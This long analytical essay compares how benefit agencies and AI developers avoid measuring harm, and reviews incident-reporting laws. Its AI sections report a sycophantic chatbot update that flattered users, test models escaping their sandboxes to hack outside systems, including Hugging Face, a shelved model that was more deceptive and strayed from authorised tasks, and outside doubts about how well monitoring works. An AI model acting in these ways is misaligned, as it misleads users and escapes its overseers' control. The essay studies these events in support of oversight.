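Repetition is good evidence that the ignorance was not a simple accident, but weaker evidence of a common plan. People can contribute to the same silence for different reasons. A junior official may soften an email to a powerful colleague, a lawyer may wait for instructions, and an executive may fear a leak. *Knowing what not to know*, a study of policy advisers, describes how they avoid blame through habits such as feigned ignorance and selective knowledge. It urges practitioners to look for these habits in their own work, which suggests that people can fall into them without quite deciding to.

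Other writers put less weight on intention. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, studies the Dutch scandal using methods from system safety, a field that traces accidents to how the parts of a system interact. It looks for hazards in the whole arrangement of laws, data and offices, and these hazards can harm people even if every official acts in good faith. This approach is compatible with McGoey's, since an official's reason to keep quiet could be one of the hazards. Moynihan's *Robodebt* compares the Australian scheme with the Dutch one and calls fraud prevention a "blind spot", a term that Hannah and Botterill consider too weak.

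In his 2021 judgment in the Robodebt class action, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia called the scheme a massive failure of public administration and thought its flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials. But he saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful, and wrote that, given a choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, "one should usually choose a stuff up". He was writing before the royal commission obtained the departments' emails, which revealed a good deal of concealment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had seen those emails and still quoted him with approval in 2026, although it found that two officials had intentionally misled others.

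Hannah and Botterill are therefore persuasive about how officials protected Robodebt after 2016, but less so about why nobody measured its errors in the first place. Their description fits HMRC poorly. The second Dutch inquiry leaves open whether the ignorance was deliberate, because it called all three branches of government "blind" to their unjust treatment of citizens but also found that the administrative courts ignored devastating results "which they were aware of".

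### Three ways of not knowing

An agency may never look for its errors, may look at the wrong thing, or may have people who find errors and don't report them. Most of the cases involve more than one of these failures.

| Case | Never looked | Looked at the wrong thing | Found out but did not pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | How many debts were too high | How many debts the pilot raised and how people responded | Legal advice from 2014; PwC's report |
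| Dutch childcare benefits | How many parents were innocent | How much money rejected applications saved | Palmen's memo |
| HMRC | How many silent families were eligible | How many enquiries found someone ineligible | No sign of this |
| Michigan | How many fraud findings were wrong, until 2016 | No clear sign of this | No clear sign of this |

Each failure needs a different remedy. A new metric could have helped with HMRC's pilot, because the data on eligible families already existed and HMRC only had to use them.

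Adding a metric helps much less when an agency never checks for harm, because someone still has to gather the facts. HMRC could add "eligible families who did not reply" to its monthly report, but it would have no figure to enter until staff investigated a sample of the families who had not replied. The most direct remedy is a rule that requires regular sampling, whether or not managers expect to find problems.

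If people are already withholding what they know, a new metric may make matters worse by giving them another embarrassing figure to hide. They can also define the metric so that the figure is never embarrassing. On Musolino's view that a debt based on the available information was not an error, ministers could have quoted a very low error rate. It would be better here to require disclosure, protect staff who speak up, and give outsiders access to the original files.

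Staff also need to hear what went wrong. In *Robodebt and the limits of learning*, Casey and Maley used freedom of information material from more than 100 Australian agencies to study whether leaders had explained the lessons of Robodebt to their employees. They treat this communication as a precondition for learning.

None of these remedies deals with people who know about the harm and accept it. The Dutch managers who assumed that 20% of the parents were innocent went ahead anyway. A precise figure would have helped their critics but might not have changed the managers' minds.

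### What inquiries cannot show

In the first table, Robodebt has the most documented reasons, followed by the Dutch case, HMRC and then Michigan. Readers should be cautious about this ranking because it roughly matches how thoroughly outsiders have investigated officials' conduct. Australian and Dutch officials had to answer questions under oath. The British auditors did not question anyone under oath about their motives, and most of what is known about Michigan comes from audits, court cases and journalism. Fear of liability may therefore be missing from the last two columns because nobody has searched the emails for it.

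Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In early 2015, Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a document saying that the plan might need new legislation. The later cabinet proposal said it would not. The conflict is easy to see when the documents are side by side, but the cabinet committee's members worked mainly from summaries, in meetings of four to six hours over six to eight weeks. The royal commission thought Morrison should have asked what had changed, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it unsurprising that he had not noticed.

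Testimony can be unreliable because witnesses have reputations to protect and memories fade. Terry Weber of PwC told the royal commission that Campbell might have told him the report was not required, but he could not recall. He later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that he would have remembered such a conversation. The commission concluded that Golightly had acted alone, partly because of Campbell's sworn denial. That conclusion may well be correct, but Golightly had died before either inquiry began and could not give her own account.

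The most serious limit is that the evidence comes from inquiries into scandals. An agency with savings targets, divided responsibility and poor records may still treat people fairly, but no inquiry will publish its emails. Without such agencies for comparison, nobody can say how much any of the seven reasons raises the risk of a disaster. Most of the research also studies scandals, so it has the same problem. A fair test would choose agencies before anyone knew which of them had gone wrong. The American food stamp reviews come closest, since every state must take part whether or not anyone suspects a problem, but they measure errors and don't record whether officials wanted to know about them.

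## Do AI developers measure the harm their own models do?

US states can measure their food stamp errors because a reviewer can work out what a household should have received. Companies that build AI models seldom have such a clear standard, but they are otherwise in much the same position as the benefit agencies. They choose how to measure their own products, work to launch dates, and know that any written estimate of the harm they cause could become evidence in a lawsuit.

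The comparison has limits, because a welfare recipient cannot take their claim to a rival department, while someone who dislikes a chatbot can usually switch to another. Developers therefore lose money over some of their failures, which gives them a reason to notice. That incentive does not help people who like a product that is bad for them, or people who never used it, such as the owner of a computer that an AI agent breaks into.

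The harms also vary more. The main question Robodebt raised about each person was how much they owed. A chatbot can give bad medical advice, help a fraudster or encourage a delusion, and no single error rate covers all three. Often there is no agreed ground truth either. Payslips settle what a casual worker earned, but two psychiatrists can disagree about whether a reply to a distressed person was good.

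Some of the harms that developers assess have not yet happened. A company that thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe has no past cases to sample, so it has to argue from what the models can do, how they behave in tests and what its safeguards would stop.

Developers are better placed than the agencies were to find their systems' errors. The Australian department stopped collecting the payslips that would have exposed its errors, but a chatbot company often has the whole conversation and can ask a newer model the same question. However, the company usually has no record of what the user did next.

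### An update that passed its tests

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a tendency that AI researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

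OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a sycophantic model passed the company's launch checks. The model generally did well on the standard sets of test conversations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The company decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

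The A/B tests were a poor way to detect this fault, because many people enjoy flattery. The tests also relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company had added a new training signal based on the same kind of rating. Training had therefore pushed the model towards the kind of result that scored well in the tests.

HMRC's pilot had produced a count of the eligible families it affected, but OpenAI had no equivalent figure. Its only warning came from people's impressions, which are easy to set aside when the numbers look good. Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and flaws in a model's personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned malicious users, and the company had used its tests for deception and hallucination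 mainly to track progress.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update properly and that its release notes contained too little information about the changes. This made it harder for outsiders to trace a change in the chatbot's behaviour to the update.

The company reversed its mistake within days, far faster than any of the benefit agencies. But its account contains no estimate of how many people received a harmful reply or what happened to them. The company could have estimated that number by taking a random sample of conversations from those days, running the same messages through the old model, and asking reviewers to compare the replies without knowing which model had written them.

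### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

Six months later OpenAI published some numbers about its users' mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of people using ChatGPT in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
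| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The choice of denominator matters as much here as it did for benefit checks. A weekly rate of 0.15% is 150,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT that week. The share over a whole year would presumably be higher, since different people have crises in different weeks. The share of messages makes the same problem look smaller. In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

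To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and used an automated system to search real traffic for matches. It acknowledged that because such conversations are so rare, a system that finds a useful share of them will also produce false positives.

A hypothetical example shows how much detection errors can distort an estimate. Suppose that 1,500 people in a million show signs of suicidal planning, and that a detector finds 1,200 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. About 45% of its 2,200 flags would be wrong, and a company that simply counted flags would report a rate of 0.22% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI did not publish how often its own flags were wrong or how many cases it missed, so the true rates could be higher or lower than its estimates.

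Even a perfect count would show only how many users were in distress, and many of them would have been in distress without ChatGPT. A closer measure of harm would include how often the chatbot responded badly to these people. OpenAI estimated that an updated model had cut the rate of undesirable responses in real use by 65% for conversations about suicide, but it did not publish the starting rate. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. The company must have had estimates of both rates to calculate the change. DWP similarly left out the rates behind its ratios between groups.

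OpenAI did publish absolute results for its tests. The updated model gave a satisfactory response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose these conversations because they were hard for its models, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to suicidal users in general. OpenAI cautions in a technical addendum that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

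The company also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 responses. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two labels would agree about half the time, so the clinicians shared a loose standard. A small difference between two models' ratings could easily depend on which clinicians did the rating.

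OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models, which filled part of the gap in testing that the April update had exposed. It also warned that later measurements might not be comparable with these, because it expected to keep changing its definitions and tools.

### Account bans and appeals

The system for banning users is the closest thing an AI company has to a benefit check. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks for accounts that break its rules, closes them, and lets their owners appeal. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes using both proactive detection and user reports.

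Anthropic publishes the totals every six months. The 2024 figures below come from Anthropic (2025), and the 2025 appeals figures come from Anthropic's later update. The number of bans in the 2025 period is Anthropic's figure as reproduced by No AI Lockout, which campaigns for people who have lost access to their accounts.

| | July to December 2024 | July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 1.45 million |
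| Appeals | 36,000 | 52,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 1,700 |
| Overturned as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Overturned as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.12% |

In the six months between these periods, Anthropic (2025) banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals. Appeals hardly fell when bans dropped by more than a third. The ratios are rough because some appeals concern bans from an earlier period.

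The figures don't establish how many accounts Anthropic bans by mistake, for the same reasons that Robodebt's appeals were a poor guide. There may be almost no mistaken bans, and many of the accounts could belong to spammers or fraudsters who open a new account instead of appealing. But if 1% of the bans in late 2025 were wrong, 14,500 accounts were wrongly banned, and appeals corrected at most 1,700 of them. The campaign complains that ordinary users have only "a form and silence". Anthropic also decides the appeals itself, whereas Australians could eventually take a disputed debt to a tribunal.

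The totals also mix very different cases. Anthropic can suspend or close an account for dangerous use, for breaking its commercial terms, or because the user is in a country where it does not offer the service. The harm from a wrong decision may range from losing a hobby to losing a tool used for work.

Wrongful bans are one harm that a company could measure by ordinary random sampling. If reviewers examined 1,600 randomly chosen bans and found that 1% were wrong, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. This review would not measure any harm that Claude itself does, because a chatbot can hurt people without anyone breaking the rules.

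### How Anthropic searched for incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems while being tested on their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did.

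Anthropic's own search missed some transcripts. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found them in August while preparing material for an outside review by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched far more widely. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

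Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but four is a small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. Staff also knew what those four looked like when they designed the search. A better test would be to hide a few dozen realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

People also disagreed about what to call the incidents. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic had attributed them to the configuration error rather than to misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend). Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the letter in a list of criticisms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it could have been handled better (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The label matters because a company that records such an event as a configuration error may leave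 it out of its count of model misbehaviour, even though the same event can be both.

### What METR could see and the public could not

Anthropic also publishes an assessment of the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the claims that make up the argument on misalignment. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Other claims concern the safeguards that would probably limit the damage, including monitoring of how staff use the models. The company also had Claude review the assessment.

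Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company gave the hacking incidents as the reason. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests, and revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An organisation that only wanted to look safe would probably not have disclosed either.

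In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

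That last doubt is the most damaging, because a reassuring result is weak evidence if the method would have produced it even when the risk was high. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider initially sees a 10% chance that the risk is high. If a method reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 5% of the time when it is high, a "low" result should reduce the outsider's estimate to about 0.6%. If the method instead reports "low" 70% of the time when the risk is high, the estimate should fall only to about 7.6%. METR could therefore agree with Anthropic's conclusion and still think poorly of the evidence for it.

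An argument that relies on a model's limited abilities also has to be made again for each more capable model. Anthropic already had such a model, which outsiders could not try. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased system, called Model 2, that was more capable than the company's strongest released model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The published version left out some passages. Some of the examples in those passages led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful outside reader could have been too optimistic about it. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove parts of it, but did neither. Its comments led METR to make small changes to wording and method, but not to its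 conclusions.

METR (2026) had found a similar problem in May with an earlier report from Anthropic. It agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but was persuaded by what people had since learned about the model, partly from METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, a small version of HMRC's mistake with families who did not reply. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

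### Anthropic's case for private access

Anthropic has responded to the missing evidence by showing more evidence to selected outsiders. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before METR's October review, the company argued that it could not release everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It had therefore begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that METR could publish its own conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members had company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic could still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

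The first results, published on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

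The missing evidence matters because the two organisations did not entirely agree. Anthropic has a threshold for early warning that AI is accelerating its development. SiliconANGLE describes this threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with before AI began to help. In August the company said it had not reached the threshold, though it was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Readers cannot settle the disagreement from the published evidence. Even people who had seen all the evidence were uncertain, since METR noted that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations.

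METR is in a better position than PwC was in its Robodebt review because it can publish its conclusions. But METR's access depends on an agreement with the AI developer, whereas the National Audit Office has a legal right to access.

### When a company's own tests stop a release

A developer's own tests can affect whether it releases a model, even when outsiders cannot check them. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

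In April 2025 the company released a model despite its testers' unease. It later gave up a planned release because of bad test results, even though a delay can lose it customers. None of the benefit agencies called off a programme before launch because of its own figures on wrong accusations, although Amsterdam abandoned its model after a pilot.

OpenAI's decision about Astra may reflect the pressure on the company that autumn as much as its normal practice. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a slowdown on 18 August, after one of its agents surprised officials by hacking another AI firm, Hugging Face, during testing in July. OpenAI delayed another release for a safety review that same week.

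Outsiders also cannot tell from one cancelled release how reliable the tests are. Even if the tests were right about that model, no announcement would include the number of dangerous models that passed unnoticed. To judge the tests, outsiders would need the pass mark, the scores of the models that OpenAI did release, and some check on whether those models later behaved as the tests predicted.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

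A company's tests are useful to outsiders only if its staff can talk about them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings.

OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open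 disagreement about safety.

Both sides could be partly right. A company that lets evaluators see confidential material needs rules about who may share what, and an employee who believes in the work may still break them. But a company can also enforce a reasonable rule in a way that makes other employees more cautious. Without the messages and the policy, outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate. In Robodebt, a royal commission obtained the emails, but only years after staff such as Colleen Taylor had raised concerns.

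Whoever is right about these three, other researchers will probably tell METR less if they are unsure what they may share. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing its rules for contact with evaluators and letting staff ask someone outside their chain of command before they share something.

### Sampling real conversations

An AI company could check a random sample of real conversations, as the benefit agencies could have checked their decisions, but it would have to do so in stages. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, so a random sample of 400 users would contain, on average, fewer than one such person. To find 400 of them, reviewers would have to review the conversations of about 267,000 users.

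It would be cheaper to have clinicians read a random sample of 400 conversations flagged by a detector. That would show how often the flags are wrong and how often the chatbot responded badly. If two clinicians each spent 15 minutes on every conversation, the reading would take 200 hours, a small cost for a large company. Finding out what the detector misses would take far more reading. In the earlier invented example, it missed 300 people among almost a million, so a sample of 10,000 unflagged users would include only about three of them.

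Privacy is the more serious objection. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may not have expected a stranger to read it. Removing names helps, but a long personal conversation can identify its author without one. If companies ask for consent, the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, which is also the problem with DWP's equality questionnaire. If people stop confiding in chatbots because they fear being read, some may lose the only help they would have sought. A collection of such conversations would also attract hackers. A company could reduce these risks, but not remove them, by letting only a few clinicians read the sample on secure machines, deleting it afterwards and publishing only totals.

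None of this would reveal what happened to people after they closed the chat. To find out, a company would need follow-up surveys or cooperation with health services, which intrude even more.

### Someone responsible for each measure

HMRC's Child Benefit project had no senior owner, and nobody senior at OpenAI seems to have been responsible for sycophancy. A named person responsible for each kind of harm would at least have had to say before the launch that no measurement existed.

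The post would cost little in salary, but it would slow launches, since each would have to wait for another person's approval. It would also be worthless without the power to delay a launch. Christopher Hood's work on blame suggests that, without that power, the company would have someone to blame after a failure but would have done nothing to prevent it.

Publishing the person's name could expose them to harassment, and someone who oversees tests for biological or hacking risks could become a target for spies. The company could publish the job title and give the name only to its reviewers.

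### Thresholds set in advance

OpenAI had not decided before April 2025 how much its testers' impressions should matter, so it had to weigh them against good test results just before a launch. Amsterdam's officials, by contrast, had decided in advance which errors to count.

Anthropic set a threshold early for the pace of its research, but METR still could not say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed it. Companies also change their thresholds. The August risk report lists updated ones for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a threshold written before anyone understood a risk may measure the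 wrong thing. But a company that changes a threshold could also report its results against the old one for a year or so, so that readers could see whether the change turned a fail into a pass.

The main drawback of a strict threshold is that a false alarm could delay a harmless product. Publishing a precise threshold for hacking ability is also a security risk, because attackers can infer from it roughly what the released models can do. Developers who know exactly what a model has to pass can train it to do well on that test without making it safer. Giving the exact threshold to an outside reviewer before the test, and publishing it later, would address the security risk and part of the training problem. For harms to users, a strict threshold may also require more monitoring of private conversations, since rare events are hard to measure from a small sample.

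### Reviewers who are free to publish

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic removed far more from what METR wrote after giving METR more access. This suggests a trade-off between how much reviewers can see and how much they can publish, since a company that knew its reviewers could publish anything would probably show them less.

Anthropic's stated reason for the removals is also reasonable. If faster AI development is dangerous, helping rivals to speed up is dangerous too. But the same secrecy protects the company's commercial lead, and a reader can't tell which purpose a particular deletion served. Someone other than the company, such as a government auditor with access to the full text, could decide what to remove. Reviewers could also have unconditional rights to publish their conclusions and to reveal when those conclusions depend on evidence that the company withheld. METR had a version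 of the second right in November.

Reviewers inside a company may also see users' conversations and employees' private messages, so they need their own confidentiality rules. Few people can do this work. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Evaluators will find it harder to stay independent in other ways if a few organisations review every large developer and need each developer's goodwill to be allowed back.

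## Will incident reporting bring the missing data to light?

METR sees only what a company agrees to show it, but the European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring developers of advanced AI to report serious incidents to an official body. These reports could alert regulators to events they would otherwise never hear of, but they are much less suited to showing how often a system does harm.

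An incident reaches the regulator only if someone notices it, recognises it as reportable and sends the report. In a hypothetical example, two companies each handle 100 million conversations a month.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share noticed | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those recognised as reportable | 75% | 50% |
| Share of those reported | 90% | 80% |
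| Reports the regulator receives | 108 | 80 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 2 | 10 |

Company B causes five times as many incidents but files fewer reports, so a regulator who relied on the reports would inspect the wrong company. If the companies differed in size, the regulator would also need to know how much people used each product. A rise in reports could mean that a company is doing more harm, has more users or has started looking for incidents properly.

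Listing the automated systems an organisation uses is much easier than finding the harm they do, but even that kind of self-reporting can go wrong. California's state agencies must tell the technology department each year which high-risk automated decision systems they use. In 2025 they reported none. A year later they reported six, including some they had failed to report before, according to *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026).

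### The laws in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits, and for the most capable general-purpose models.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has delayed the duties for those systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act a few days before 2 August 2026, the starting date given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page. According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), by the law firm Abreu Advogados, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in fields such as employment, migration and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 73 probably has little practical effect until then. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their existing systems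 into line.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" any serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

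California's law, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways
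- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York copied this list almost word for word into the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

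| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: most capable general-purpose models | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | In practice, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
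| What counts | A death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | The four kinds of incident above | Same as California |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
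| What starts the clock | Becoming aware of the incident | Becoming aware of the incident | "Discovering" the incident | Deciding that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it did |
| What the public sees | No report required | No report required | Anonymised yearly totals, first due 1 January 2027 | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

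In both American states, the duty to report covers every developer above the computing threshold, but the fines apply only to those with revenues of more than $500 million a year. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold would break the law by failing to report an incident, but the attorney general could not fine it under that law.

A federal law could change who receives the reports, though Congress has yet to pass one. Both states may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's. New York would still require a copy of each report, while California would accept a federal rule even if it didn't require developers to send the state anything.

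### Which harms fall below the thresholds

The first big test of California's law came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face. The state decided that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising given the law's text, because the hack apparently injured nobody and did nowhere near $1 billion in damage, and agents that hack another company are not necessarily deceiving their own developer.

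Few people have defended the result. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his broader earlier bill instead of vetoing it. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, a report for the state government recommended that California expand incident reporting and make independent safety testing compulsory. These proposals are not yet law. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

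The thresholds also leave out harm that builds up from many small cases. In California, the 50 victims or $1 billion must come from a single incident. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to 10,000 people in separate conversations and injured a few hundred of them, a developer could treat this as 10,000 separate incidents and report none of them. Wrongful account bans and wrongly refused requests would fall far below the thresholds. A suicide after a long conversation with a chatbot would probably not count either, unless someone argued that the developer had lost control of the model.

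The EU's threshold is much lower, since one death is enough if an AI system led to it "directly or indirectly". The EU also counts breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. This is the only part of these definitions that might cover a wrongly stopped benefit.

### HMRC's checks under the EU definition

HMRC's 2025 rollout stopped payments to about 14,000 eligible families. The AI Act does not apply in Britain, but if an EU country had run the same checks after the new rules took effect, the case would show how far the fundamental-rights clause might reach.

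The country's tax authority would first have to decide whether it was using an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers from its input how to generate an output. A search of travel records for absences longer than a fixed limit would probably not qualify, and neither would Robodebt's averaging. Two of the most harmful systems could therefore fall outside the law because their technology was too simple.

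If a machine-learning model had picked out the families, though, a wrong flag could be an "incident or malfunctioning". The European Commission's draft guidance gives misclassifications as an example, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*.

The harm is harder to classify. A family with one child lost a little over £100 a month, which is unlikely to count as "serious harm to property". The total for 14,000 such families would be about £1.6 million a month, but it is unclear from the definition whether the losses should be added together. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the Act's definition are vague or undefined.

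To report under the remaining heading, fundamental rights, officials would have to recognise that they had probably broken a law, perhaps the data protection rule that personal data must be accurate. An agency that believes it has done nothing wrong would see no breach to report. HMRC had assessed the risk of wrongly flagging families as "remote", and in Australia the department maintained for years that averaging was lawful.

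The timing would not have helped much either. HMRC realised in mid-October that it needed to act, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen around the end of the month, just as HMRC stopped opening new enquiries. HMRC did not have a correct count of eligible families until months later. The regulator might have received one report, after most of the harm had happened and without a reliable count. The report would also have left out eligible families who never replied.

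### When it pays not to look

Under all of these duties, a developer has to report a harm only after learning of it, so laws meant to uncover harms can give developers a reason not to look for them.

Anthropic's staff did not discover the January 2026 break-in by one of its models until August. If it had been serious enough to report in California, the 15-day reporting deadline would have run from that discovery. Anthropic does not seem to have delayed on purpose, but a company that did would be in the same legal position.

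New York's wording is stricter. The 72 hours begin when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody has formally decided that one has. This would make it harder to behave as the Australian department did in 2017, when its lawyers had a list of ten tribunal decisions against its debts and treated each as a separate case. But the 72 hours do not begin if the developer never learns those facts because it deleted the logs or never searched them.

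The EU relies less on what developers happen to notice. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as people use them. The law also requires providers of general-purpose models to "keep track of" serious incidents. The code of practice asks them to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. Failing to look for problems can itself be a breach, though these rules could still fail in practice if a provider designs weak monitoring.

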